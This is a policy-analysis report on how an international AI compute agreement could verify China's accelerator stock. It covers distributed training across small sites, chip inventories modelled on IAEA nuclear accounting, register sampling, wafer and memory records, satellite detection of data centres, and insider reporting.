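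The team also actually trained a 12-billion-parameter model, using eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower over the same distances, though Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run with that method would have reserved more bandwidth.

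A model trained across several sites also has to be as good as one trained at a single site. With eight groups, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training on standard tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. With sixteen, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, a gap they expect larger models and more data to close. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that researchers had mostly compared how well such models predict text and had rarely tested them on practical tasks. Douillard and colleagues report that the paper's own variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, and they take this as a sign that the details of the method matter. DeepSeek V3 has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest model in their quality tests, so it is still a guess that training across sites would match ordinary training at frontier scale.

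Other groups have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model and calls it the largest of its kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes to the model, over connections with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of at most 110. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a 10-billion-parameter model.

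Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 to Llama 2's 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled, since the data and training recipes differ. Llama 2 was also far from the frontier by 2026.

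Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of the total for Grok 4, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). The computation used by the largest such projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade. It thinks that frontier training over the internet is probably feasible as engineering, but that the projects will struggle to find enough chips. A government or a large company would not have that problem, because it would be using its own chips.

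### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. If the chips all have to be in one place, a verifier can concentrate on sites of that size. But if the developer can spread them across 20 sites with 5,000 each, a list of sites with more than 10,000 chips will include none of them. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as nothing restricts frontier development. An agreement that puts burdens on big sites would give developers a reason to build smaller ones, whether or not they meant to break any rule.

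Scher and Thiergart think a government would pay 30% more to split training across sites, a figure they chose purely for illustration. The real extra cost could be higher or lower. If the extra compute that Epoch AI reports for eight sites keeps growing at the same rate as sites are added, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one. If the results of Douillard and colleagues hold for 20 sites and much larger models, the extra compute could be close to zero.

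The developer can also accept a longer training run. A 30% penalty would extend a 90-day run to 117 days, and an 80% penalty would extend it to about 160 days. The delay would hurt a company racing its competitors, but a government might not mind.

Bandwidth would not be a serious obstacle either. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each step takes 33 seconds, so that 235,000 steps fit into 90 days. Exchanging one of the model's 24 fragments per step, at 4 bits per parameter, would take about 5 gigabits a second in each direction. Google's 12-billion-parameter run used links of up to that speed.

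Reliability used to be a better objection to splitting a run across sites. When every site has to finish a step before any can start the next, one broken link stops the whole run. With the method of Douillard and colleagues, the other sites carry on and the missing one catches up later. They simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that something broke roughly every 26 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, the system did useful work 58% of the time, even though it could drop broken machines and continue. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88%, so some division makes very large runs more reliable.

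The same researchers trained a small model on two generations of Google's chips at once. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, but the results were about as good as when every group waited for the slowest. This is somewhat relevant to China, where developers have a mix of Huawei chips and several Nvidia models. Combining those would be harder because Huawei and Nvidia chips run different software.

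Baker and colleagues count chips by who controls them. Under that rule, the 20 sites would be a single cluster of 100,000 chips, but the declaration would be harder to check. An inspector can count the 5,000 chips in one hall, but cannot tell from inspecting it who decides what the chips run, or whether the same company controls the other 19 sites.

It may also be hard to identify who controls a distributed training run. At least 70 participants contributed to training Covenant-72B. They used their own chips and could leave at any time, while a blockchain-based system chose whose contributions to use. An agreement could ignore such projects for now because they are at a thousandth of frontier scale.

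Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but its outside connection would be only fast enough to answer users' questions. Answers are short pieces of text, while training has to send gradients for the whole model, so a cap should be able to allow answers and block training. The range of caps that would work has narrowed since they wrote in 2024. Participants in Covenant-72B needed no more than 110 megabits a second of upload speed, and a cap would have to be well below that. Inspectors would also have to apply the cap at every site that could contribute to a training run, so they would need a list that includes much smaller sites than the threshold was supposed to require.

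This leaves the option of a lower threshold. The table shows how many sites of a given size it would take to match a single cluster of 100,000 H100s. One column assumes no loss from splitting the training run across sites. The others roughly extrapolate Epoch AI's penalty for eight sites to larger numbers of sites.

| H100s per site | Sites needed, no penalty | Sites needed, with penalty | Total H100s, with penalty |
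|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 17 | 175,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 41 | 207,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 305 | 305,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,300 | 530,000 |

With a threshold of 1,000, a developer staying below it would need 100 to 305 sites. If the penalty applies, the developer would also need about 12% of China's official compute total. Few organisations could assemble that, and coordinating so many sites would be a large engineering project. With a threshold of 10,000, the developer would need 10 to 17 sites, which a big cloud company might already have.

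A drafter can also set the threshold by working backwards from the training run that the agreement is meant to catch. A patient developer could complete a run the size of Grok 4 with about 17,000 H100s. Divided among ten sites, that is 1,700 at each, or about 2,700 if the penalty applies. A threshold of 1,000 H100e per site would catch this run with a reasonable margin. That is a hundredth of the 100,000 that today's frontier clusters might suggest, and slightly below the scale of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues chose for their verification scheme. It would still be far from a complete inventory, since it puts only 43 of the 3,043 sites in the invented country described earlier on the list.

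The list might not stay that short. If the agreement covers a fixed level of capability and algorithms improve threefold a year, the threshold has to fall from 1,000 chips to about 110 after two years and below 40 after three. At that point the invented country would have to declare its 2,000 small sites with 95 chips each, and its list of large clusters would contain 99% of its chips.

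## Counting every accelerator: how an inventory is built and how wrong it can be

As the size threshold for declaring clusters falls, the list approaches a complete inventory, so it matters how accurately anyone can count China's chips. Outside analysts can produce a rough total, but their margin of error is several times the number of chips in a frontier training run. A more precise count would require factory records and inspections inside China.

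An inventory works like a ledger:

stock = opening inventory + production + imports − exports − retirements

The opening inventory is the count on the day the agreement takes effect. Imports include smuggled chips, and retirements are chips that have broken down or been scrapped. Suppose a country starts with 1,800,000 chips, makes 200,000, imports 30,000, exports 5,000 and retires 25,000. Its books should then show 2,000,000. If inspectors can find only 1,985,000, the 15,000-chip difference needs an explanation.

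An omission from the opening inventory is harder to notice. If the country left 50,000 chips off its first count and kept them hidden, its records could still match the physical count every year afterwards.

### How nuclear inspectors use the same sum

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps this kind of ledger for uranium and plutonium. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors then check the accounts with measurements and surveillance at the declared sites.

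To judge how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The equivalent for chips would be the number needed for a forbidden training run. That number is much less stable because it falls as algorithms improve.

The uncertainty in nuclear accounts is often larger than a significant quantity. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, since inspectors can count them exactly. But a crate of accelerators emits nothing that would reveal it, whereas uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which Baker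 says makes them unusually easy to track.

The closest precedent for checking an opening inventory is the IAEA's work in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium built up over more than a decade. To decide whether this was all the country had ever made, inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and worked out how much it could have produced. The figures did not match at first, but in 1993 the agency concluded that the declaration was consistent with the plant's output, given the normal uncertainty in such data.

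While this work was under way, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The country had declared the uranium from those weapons but not what the uranium had been used for. A chip inventory would similarly show where the chips are but not what anyone had trained on them.

South Africa was also a favourable case. Its government wanted the inspectors to believe it and had kept the records, and a single plant had made the weapons-grade uranium. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, while the IAEA was concentrating on declared facilities. Baker finds that this older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, whereas the stronger one that followed has had no *known* major failure. Under the stronger rules, inspectors can more easily visit undeclared sites.

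### A trial inventory

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate is in effect a trial run of the inventory, done without China's help. It adds up the chips that Chinese users have obtained since 2020, when Nvidia released the A100.

| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Records that would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' invoices and customs entries |
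| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Serial numbers of diverted chips |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Factory and memory records |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Cloud companies' customer records |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

About 1.8 million H100e of this is inside China. The rest is abroad and would belong in a Chinese inventory only to the extent that the agreement covers chips China controls in other countries.

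ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because analysts can work out Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China from the companies' published accounts. The main doubt there is how many A100s went to China, since Nvidia sold that model worldwide. For domestic chips, especially Huawei's, the main doubt is how to convert them to H100e.

The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends, which makes it too wide for a 90% range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives about 2.2 to 4 million. For the chips inside China, the range is 1.1 to 3.0 million if the ends are added and 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors are independent.

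The legal and domestic lines alone contain about 4.4 million physical accelerators. A third of them are H20s, which provide only about 12% of the computing power inside China. Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs make up more than three-quarters of the domestic line's H100e. The rest comes from at least nine other companies, ranging from Alibaba's chip unit, with about 470,000 chips, to Biren, with 12,000.

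ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its total. If, for illustration, 2% of the chips inside China failed permanently each year, the total would be 36,000 H100e too high after one year.

Timing causes another error. Epoch AI notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. With a two-month delay, an inventory that covered only installed chips could miss about 147,000 H100e, based on Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e.

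### Comparing the estimate with other figures

ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on demand. A different author estimated how much computing Chinese users need, and the two compared results only after both had finished. The demand estimate starts with 237,000 H100e running continuously to serve users, which requires 431,000 H100e if chips in service are busy 55% of the time. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The author then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. That raises the estimate to 2.8 million H100e.

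The two totals are almost identical, but their agreement is weak evidence because the demand-side total depends heavily on the assumed share of chips operating. That total rises to 5.6 million H100e if 10% are operating and falls to 1.9 million if 30% are.

The calculation may also count idle time twice. It divides all 558,000 H100e in service by 20%, although many of those chips are idle between requests or training runs. By the author's figures, only about 271,000 would be running at once. Dividing that number by 20% gives about 1.4 million, roughly half the published answer.

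Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e out of about 20 million. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's estimate for the same items is close, at 1.16 million, but it took many of its inputs from Epoch AI, so the two are hardly independent. For smuggled chips, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100e is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

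The official total needs more adjustment. At the end of September 2026 it was about 2.6 million H100e, which looks like a match for ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. But that is a later date, and ChinaTalk includes chips abroad. A fairer comparison is between the official total for the end of 2025, about 1.6 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China. (The official figure would be only 0.8 million if operators had reported the doubled peak that chip makers advertise.)

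Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's figure drops to about 1.4 million. The official total lies between ChinaTalk's two figures, so it does not show whether the Chinese government counts smuggled chips. A gap of 200,000 H100e is small for estimates of this kind, but it is more compute than the cluster needed to train Grok 4 in 90 days.

### How many chips can go missing

A verifier can calculate the acceptable error by dividing the number of chips needed for a forbidden run by the total stock. The table does this for three runs, using the chip counts worked out earlier. The first two rows assume the chips run at 16-bit precision and 40% of their peak speed. The last column uses the official total for September 2026 and assumes 16-bit precision.

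| Hidden run | H100s needed | Share of 1.8 million | Share of 2.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's size, in 90 days | 161,000 | 9% | 6% |
| 10^26 operations, in 90 days | 32,000 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4's size, in 11 months at 8-bit precision and 50% of peak speed | 17,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

If an inventory of 1.8 million H100e misses 9% of the chips, those chips could be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in three months. Even 1.8% could be enough for a run of 10^26 operations. The acceptable percentage shrinks as China adds chips, because a hidden cluster of the same size becomes a smaller share of the total.

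Outside estimates are far less precise than this. Even if the errors in its parts are independent, the estimate for chips inside China could be about 30% too high, or the true number could be 50% above it. Legal imports are the best-documented part, but the top of their range is 110,000 H100e above the central estimate. That difference is 6% of the whole stock, more than three times the acceptable error for a run of 10^26 operations.

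These limits assume the worst case, in which one developer has all the missing chips and can use them together. The chips might instead be broken or scattered among hundreds of owners. They might also be hard to train on. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. But a verifier who cannot find the chips cannot tell which of these is true.

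### Checking a register by random sample

Inspectors who check serial numbers at random need only a small sample. If a fraction p of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, about 229 checks give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry. The number of checks needed is practically the same for a register of 100,000 chips as for one of 4 million.

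The amount of compute that a 1% fault rate can conceal depends on the type of chip. In a register of 4.4 million chips, 1% is 44,000 false entries. These would amount to 6,600 H100e if they were all H20s, but about 110,000 H100e if they were all Nvidia B200s, each of which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Inspectors should therefore sample powerful chips at a higher rate, much as financial auditors focus more on large invoices.

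Sampling the register can show that an entry is false, but it cannot find a chip missing from it. To find missing chips, inspectors have to start from another list, such as the serial numbers of every chip a factory made, and check whether a random sample of them appears in the register. If 1.8% of the factory's chips were missing from the register, 127 such checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 9% were missing, 25 checks would be enough. This only works if the factory's list is complete.

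A single mismatch could easily be a typing error. If honest mistakes affect about 1% of entries, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to measure the rate to within half a percentage point, which is still few for a country with millions of chips. The checks would also have to cover many separate sites, because inspectors would learn little about one hall from checking a thousand chips in another.

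Chips can move between inspections too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and then install cameras to make sure they stay there. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to a chip and use the delay in its replies to estimate how far away it is. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Existing chips are probably not secure enough, so this method would help more with future production than with the opening inventory.

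### Reconstructing production from wafers and memory

Inspectors could check a factory's list of serial numbers against the materials that went in. Chip makers print many processor dies on a silicon wafer, cut them out and discard the faulty ones. Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size.

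The proportion of dies that work, called the yield, is a commercial secret. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of much smaller phone-chip dies work. At the same defect density, about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies would work. One wafer would then provide enough good dies for 25 accelerators, or nearly 13 H100e. A hidden stock of 161,000 H100e would take about 13,000 wafers.

A diversion of this size would be less than 2% of a year's supply. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Inspectors would need precise wafer records to notice the diversion.

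A factory could also misreport its yield without hiding any wafers. If the real yield were 40% and the factory reported 35%, one good die in eight would go unrecorded. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. On that scale, the false yield would hide a further 150,000 accelerators, or 77,000 H100e. Inspectors would have to see the test result for each die and confirm that the rejected ones were faulty.

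Memory provides a separate check. Many accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. An Ascend 910C needs eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates the companies accumulated about 13 million of these stacks and assumes 80% went to Huawei. After subtracting the stacks Huawei had already used, including those lost to packaging faults, it concludes that enough remained at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs.

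That answer depends heavily on the assumed share. If Huawei had received 90% of the stockpile, it could have made about 410,000 more 910Cs instead, a difference of about 100,000 H100e. Warehouse records would remove most of this uncertainty.

But HBM records would miss about half of Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, and 750,000 of them to be Ascend 950PRs, which probably use memory closer to the kind found in phones. Chinese factories already make that kind in large quantities for other products, so inspectors would have trouble telling which of it went into accelerators.

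Even the source of Huawei's HBM is unclear. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume and that Huawei does not disclose its supplier. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that two Chinese companies will supply enough HBM for 240,000 accelerators this year.

### Is the supply chain narrow enough to monitor?

Scher and Thiergart consider the AI chip supply chain "narrow and amenable to monitoring". That is still largely true of advanced manufacturing inside China. SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors designed and sold by other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Huawei's accelerators depend on this class of manufacturing. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and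 Li, 2026) describes 15 AI chip companies competing for the same production lines, so inspectors at one manufacturer could track chips from many designers.

SMIC's published figures are far too coarse to show how many AI accelerators it makes. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 SMIC had capacity for 1.117 million wafers a month, counted as 8-inch wafers, and used 97.3% of it. SMIC divides its wafer revenue among phones, computers, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars, with no separate line for AI accelerators. If SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wafers are the larger 12-inch kind, advanced production is only about 12% of the total, so a large increase in accelerator output could easily go unnoticed in the overall figures.

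Inspectors at SMIC would also have missed wafers that Huawei bought abroad. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in breach of export controls. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is also building its own factories, which would give inspectors more places to watch.

Outsiders have already misjudged Huawei's output badly. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 accelerators in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. At the 910C's speed, the 400,000 chips separating those estimates would equal about 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate, but a disagreement this large would be unacceptable in a treaty inventory.

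Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double in 2026, to 1.5 million accelerators (880,000 H100e). Huawei's announcements are little help in checking this forecast. In September it claimed to have shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes" (linked groups of accelerators) to over 370 customers, but The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* notes that the company did not disclose how many accelerators each contained. If all were the 384-chip type Huawei introduced last year, they would contain about 384,000 accelerators.

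Plans for individual sites can be more informative. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If inspectors found three such sites operating at the end of 2026, they would know the production estimate was too low.

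The official totals provide one more test. China's reported AI compute grew by about 1 million H100e from the end of 2025 to the end of September 2026, assuming 16-bit precision throughout. Three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for the year would explain about 660,000. The other 350,000 could be chips from other Chinese makers, imports, older deliveries that operators had only just switched on, or Huawei production beyond Epoch AI's estimate. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart without company records, and the unexplained compute is enough for two clusters that could each train Grok 4 in 90 days.

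Outside counts become less reliable as China makes more of its own accelerators, because analysts can read Nvidia's accounts but have nothing comparable for Huawei's chips. Domestic production also makes the opening inventory harder to check the longer an agreement takes. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, every month without monitoring adds about 73,000 H100e of Huawei chips, which inspectors would later have to count from factory records.

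## Private clusters in China and the detection of an omitted large site

A list of China's largest clusters fails if it omits one large site, though a rough national count may be good enough for some agreements. The missing site would most likely belong to a company, since firms that train frontier models have little reason to offer their chips to the national computing network. At the end of March 2026, about 510,000 H100e of China's official total were not connected to the network's platform, enough for five clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

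Chinese officials probably know about most of that capacity, because a large data centre needs land, power and permits. In September 2026, for example, a local government in Inner Mongolia announced the completion filing for a new Huawei data hall. A foreign verifier would still have to find out whether Beijing had listed every site it knew about.

### Large sites on the public record

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which treats buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. The table draws on three of its profiles, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. IT power is the power that the servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

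| Site | Owner of the chips | Compute (H100e) | IT power | Chips, as inferred | Latest image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | ByteDance (speculative) | 123,000 | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | May 2026 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | Ascend 910B and 910C | August 2026 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | December 2025 |

Only Bayin Ulanqab is above 100,000 H100e, and even that is doubtful. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 88,000 to 172,000 H100e for this site, not counting uncertainty about the chips. It is also unclear who controls the site. VNET, a data-centre company, runs the campus and has said that it handles training, but ByteDance's role is a guess.

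Zhangbei is part of the state's "East Data, West Computing" programme, but that does not mean the state platform can monitor or schedule its chips.

All three are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest site. Even DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, would provide only about 82,000 H100e, so a list with a threshold of 100,000 H100e would omit it.

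For other companies, there is little evidence beyond their own claims. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

A province's total compute gives a rough idea of what the table might be missing. Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI compute, about 17% of the national total, according to Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy. That share fits the national total for the end of 2025, when Bayin Ulanqab and Horinger together had about 142,000 H100e. The two sites would then account for half of the province's roughly 280,000 H100e, and the rest could include another site of more than 100,000 H100e.

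International lists are worse at covering private Chinese clusters. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* for October 2026 lists no owners in mainland China, although Chinese companies bought Nvidia A100s legally for years and the index includes an Australian machine with just 16 of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15% of the computing performance in its database, second to the United States with about 75%. But Epoch AI's *Inclusion* explains that this database draws on research papers, news articles, press releases and existing lists. A cluster could easily be missing if its owner publishes nothing about it.

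### The power a large cluster needs

A cluster's power demand determines how visible it is. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each, so 100,000 would draw about 120 MW. Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, and multiplying that by 1.74, the general allowance in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the rest of the server and the network, gives 122 MW for 100,000.

Cooling and other overheads raise the total by 20% to 40%, to between 146 and 171 MW. The State of AI Report lists the lease of Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, at more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. That is roughly 136 MW per 100,000 GPUs, slightly below the estimated range.

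Chinese chips need more power for the same amount of computation. The next table shows power per unit of compute and the resulting power for three cluster sizes. Except in the H100 row, the ratio is Epoch AI's estimate of IT power divided by its estimate of compute. A developer willing to wait could repeat Grok 4's training with about 17,000 H100e, and a per-site threshold of 1,000 H100e would detect the same run spread over ten sites.

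| Chips | Power per H100e | 100,000 H100e | 17,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Nvidia chips (Colossus 2) | 0.85 kW | 85 MW | 14 MW | 0.9 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.2 kW | 120 MW | 20 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Ascend 910C (Bayin Ulanqab) | 1.8 kW | 180 MW | 31 MW | 1.8 MW |
| Ascend 910B and 910C (Horinger) | 2.1 kW | 210 MW | 36 MW | 2.1 MW |
| Nvidia H20 (Zhangbei) | 5.3 kW | 530 MW | 90 MW | 5.3 MW |

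An Ascend cluster therefore needs 50% to 75% more power than an H100 cluster with the same peak speed, which makes it easier to find. These ratios are no more accurate than Epoch AI's guesses about the chips, because Epoch AI usually works out a site's compute from its power.

### Finding a data centre from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. (Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables still come out.) It then estimates power from the cooling equipment:

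IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The model estimates each unit's cooling capacity from the type of equipment, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Manufacturers' data suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure. At sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on those sites, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Analysts once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for the building.

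All this assumes that someone has found the site. Epoch AI usually starts from an announcement, a news report or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by luck, as when a search for a Meta data centre in Ohio turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But if China left a site off its declaration, there might be no announcement to start from.

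Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American, so its coverage of China is probably lower. The 46% figure doesn't measure the chance that Epoch AI would notice a given large site, because it looks for the largest sites first and much of the missing compute may be in small ones.

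The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested the method on two sites. The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders good reason to doubt its schedule. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed two fenced yards and some storage units, with nothing to suggest a data centre.

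The second site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, which had 200,000 GPUs. The study identified three substations and estimated that the newest could supply about 150 MW, because it was the same size as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's plans confirmed the estimate. Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the owner had permission for 15.

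In both cases the analyst knew where to look, so neither study tests whether anyone would find an undeclared site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts it, because even very large data centres can look too generic to identify without a lead, and smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings. It considers the method best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It also recommends satellite monitoring for China, although neither case study is in China.

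Images are cheap by the standards of arms control. At the lowest commercial price the study gives, about $15 per square kilometre, one pass over all of China would cost roughly $140 million. A government could afford that and could start with the hub regions, where most of the capacity is. Examining the images would be harder than buying them, because automated detection is still mostly an idea.

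### Heat, electricity and paperwork

Ordinary photographs sometimes show whether a site is running. At Zhangbei in December 2025, Epoch AI saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers and concluded that they were off, because warm air would have melted it. At Horinger, it looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured streaks that moving fans left in the images. It also considered the amount of cooling equipment, and one of Horinger's three zones had too little for AI.

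A thermal camera could measure the heat directly. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can pick out details as small as 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research. However, the computers in a warm building could be running an online shop rather than training a model.

Electricity records would be better evidence, since a meter shows how much power a site draws and when. In Memphis, the utility published much of what analysts needed. China's main grid companies are state-owned, so the government under inspection would control the records. A satellite can show the substation and power lines but not the meter reading, and a nearby substation may serve a different customer. A large factory can also draw 120 MW, so a load of that size would not be enough to identify an AI cluster.

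Procurement and planning documents can reveal a project before construction starts. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found plans to install 80,500 of the GPUs at a single site. Developers may never obtain the chips or finish the buildings they plan. In Inner Mongolia, Trivium China found that projects already in operation accounted for only 7.46% of planned investment.

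The same documents often leave out details that a declaration would need. Xinjiang's government said it had built a data centre with 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. That is correct for 8-bit arithmetic, but at 16 bits, the precision of China's official totals, the equivalent would be about 24,000 H100s.

The largest search of this kind could also miss private clusters. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy institute SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 of them operating. It counted only sites that had been publicly announced and were described in Chinese as an "intelligent computing centre" or a "supercomputing centre". It would therefore leave out a cluster that a company built for its own use and never described with either term.

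### Insiders

People who work at a site can report what outside observers can't see, including which chips it holds and what the chips are used for. Baker and colleagues therefore make whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence three of the six main layers in their verification scheme. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

The chance of a report depends on how many people know about the site. If each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 92% with 500 insiders but only 22% with 50. These numbers are illustrative, and assuming independence probably overstates the chance of a report. Colleagues at one company answer to the same managers and face the same penalties for talking, so there may be many who are willing to talk, or none. Baker and colleagues also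 consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Insider information also needs checking. In 2026 a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in detail. Tech Buzz China compared his technical claims with public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. A treaty body would have to do similar work before accusing China of leaving out a site.

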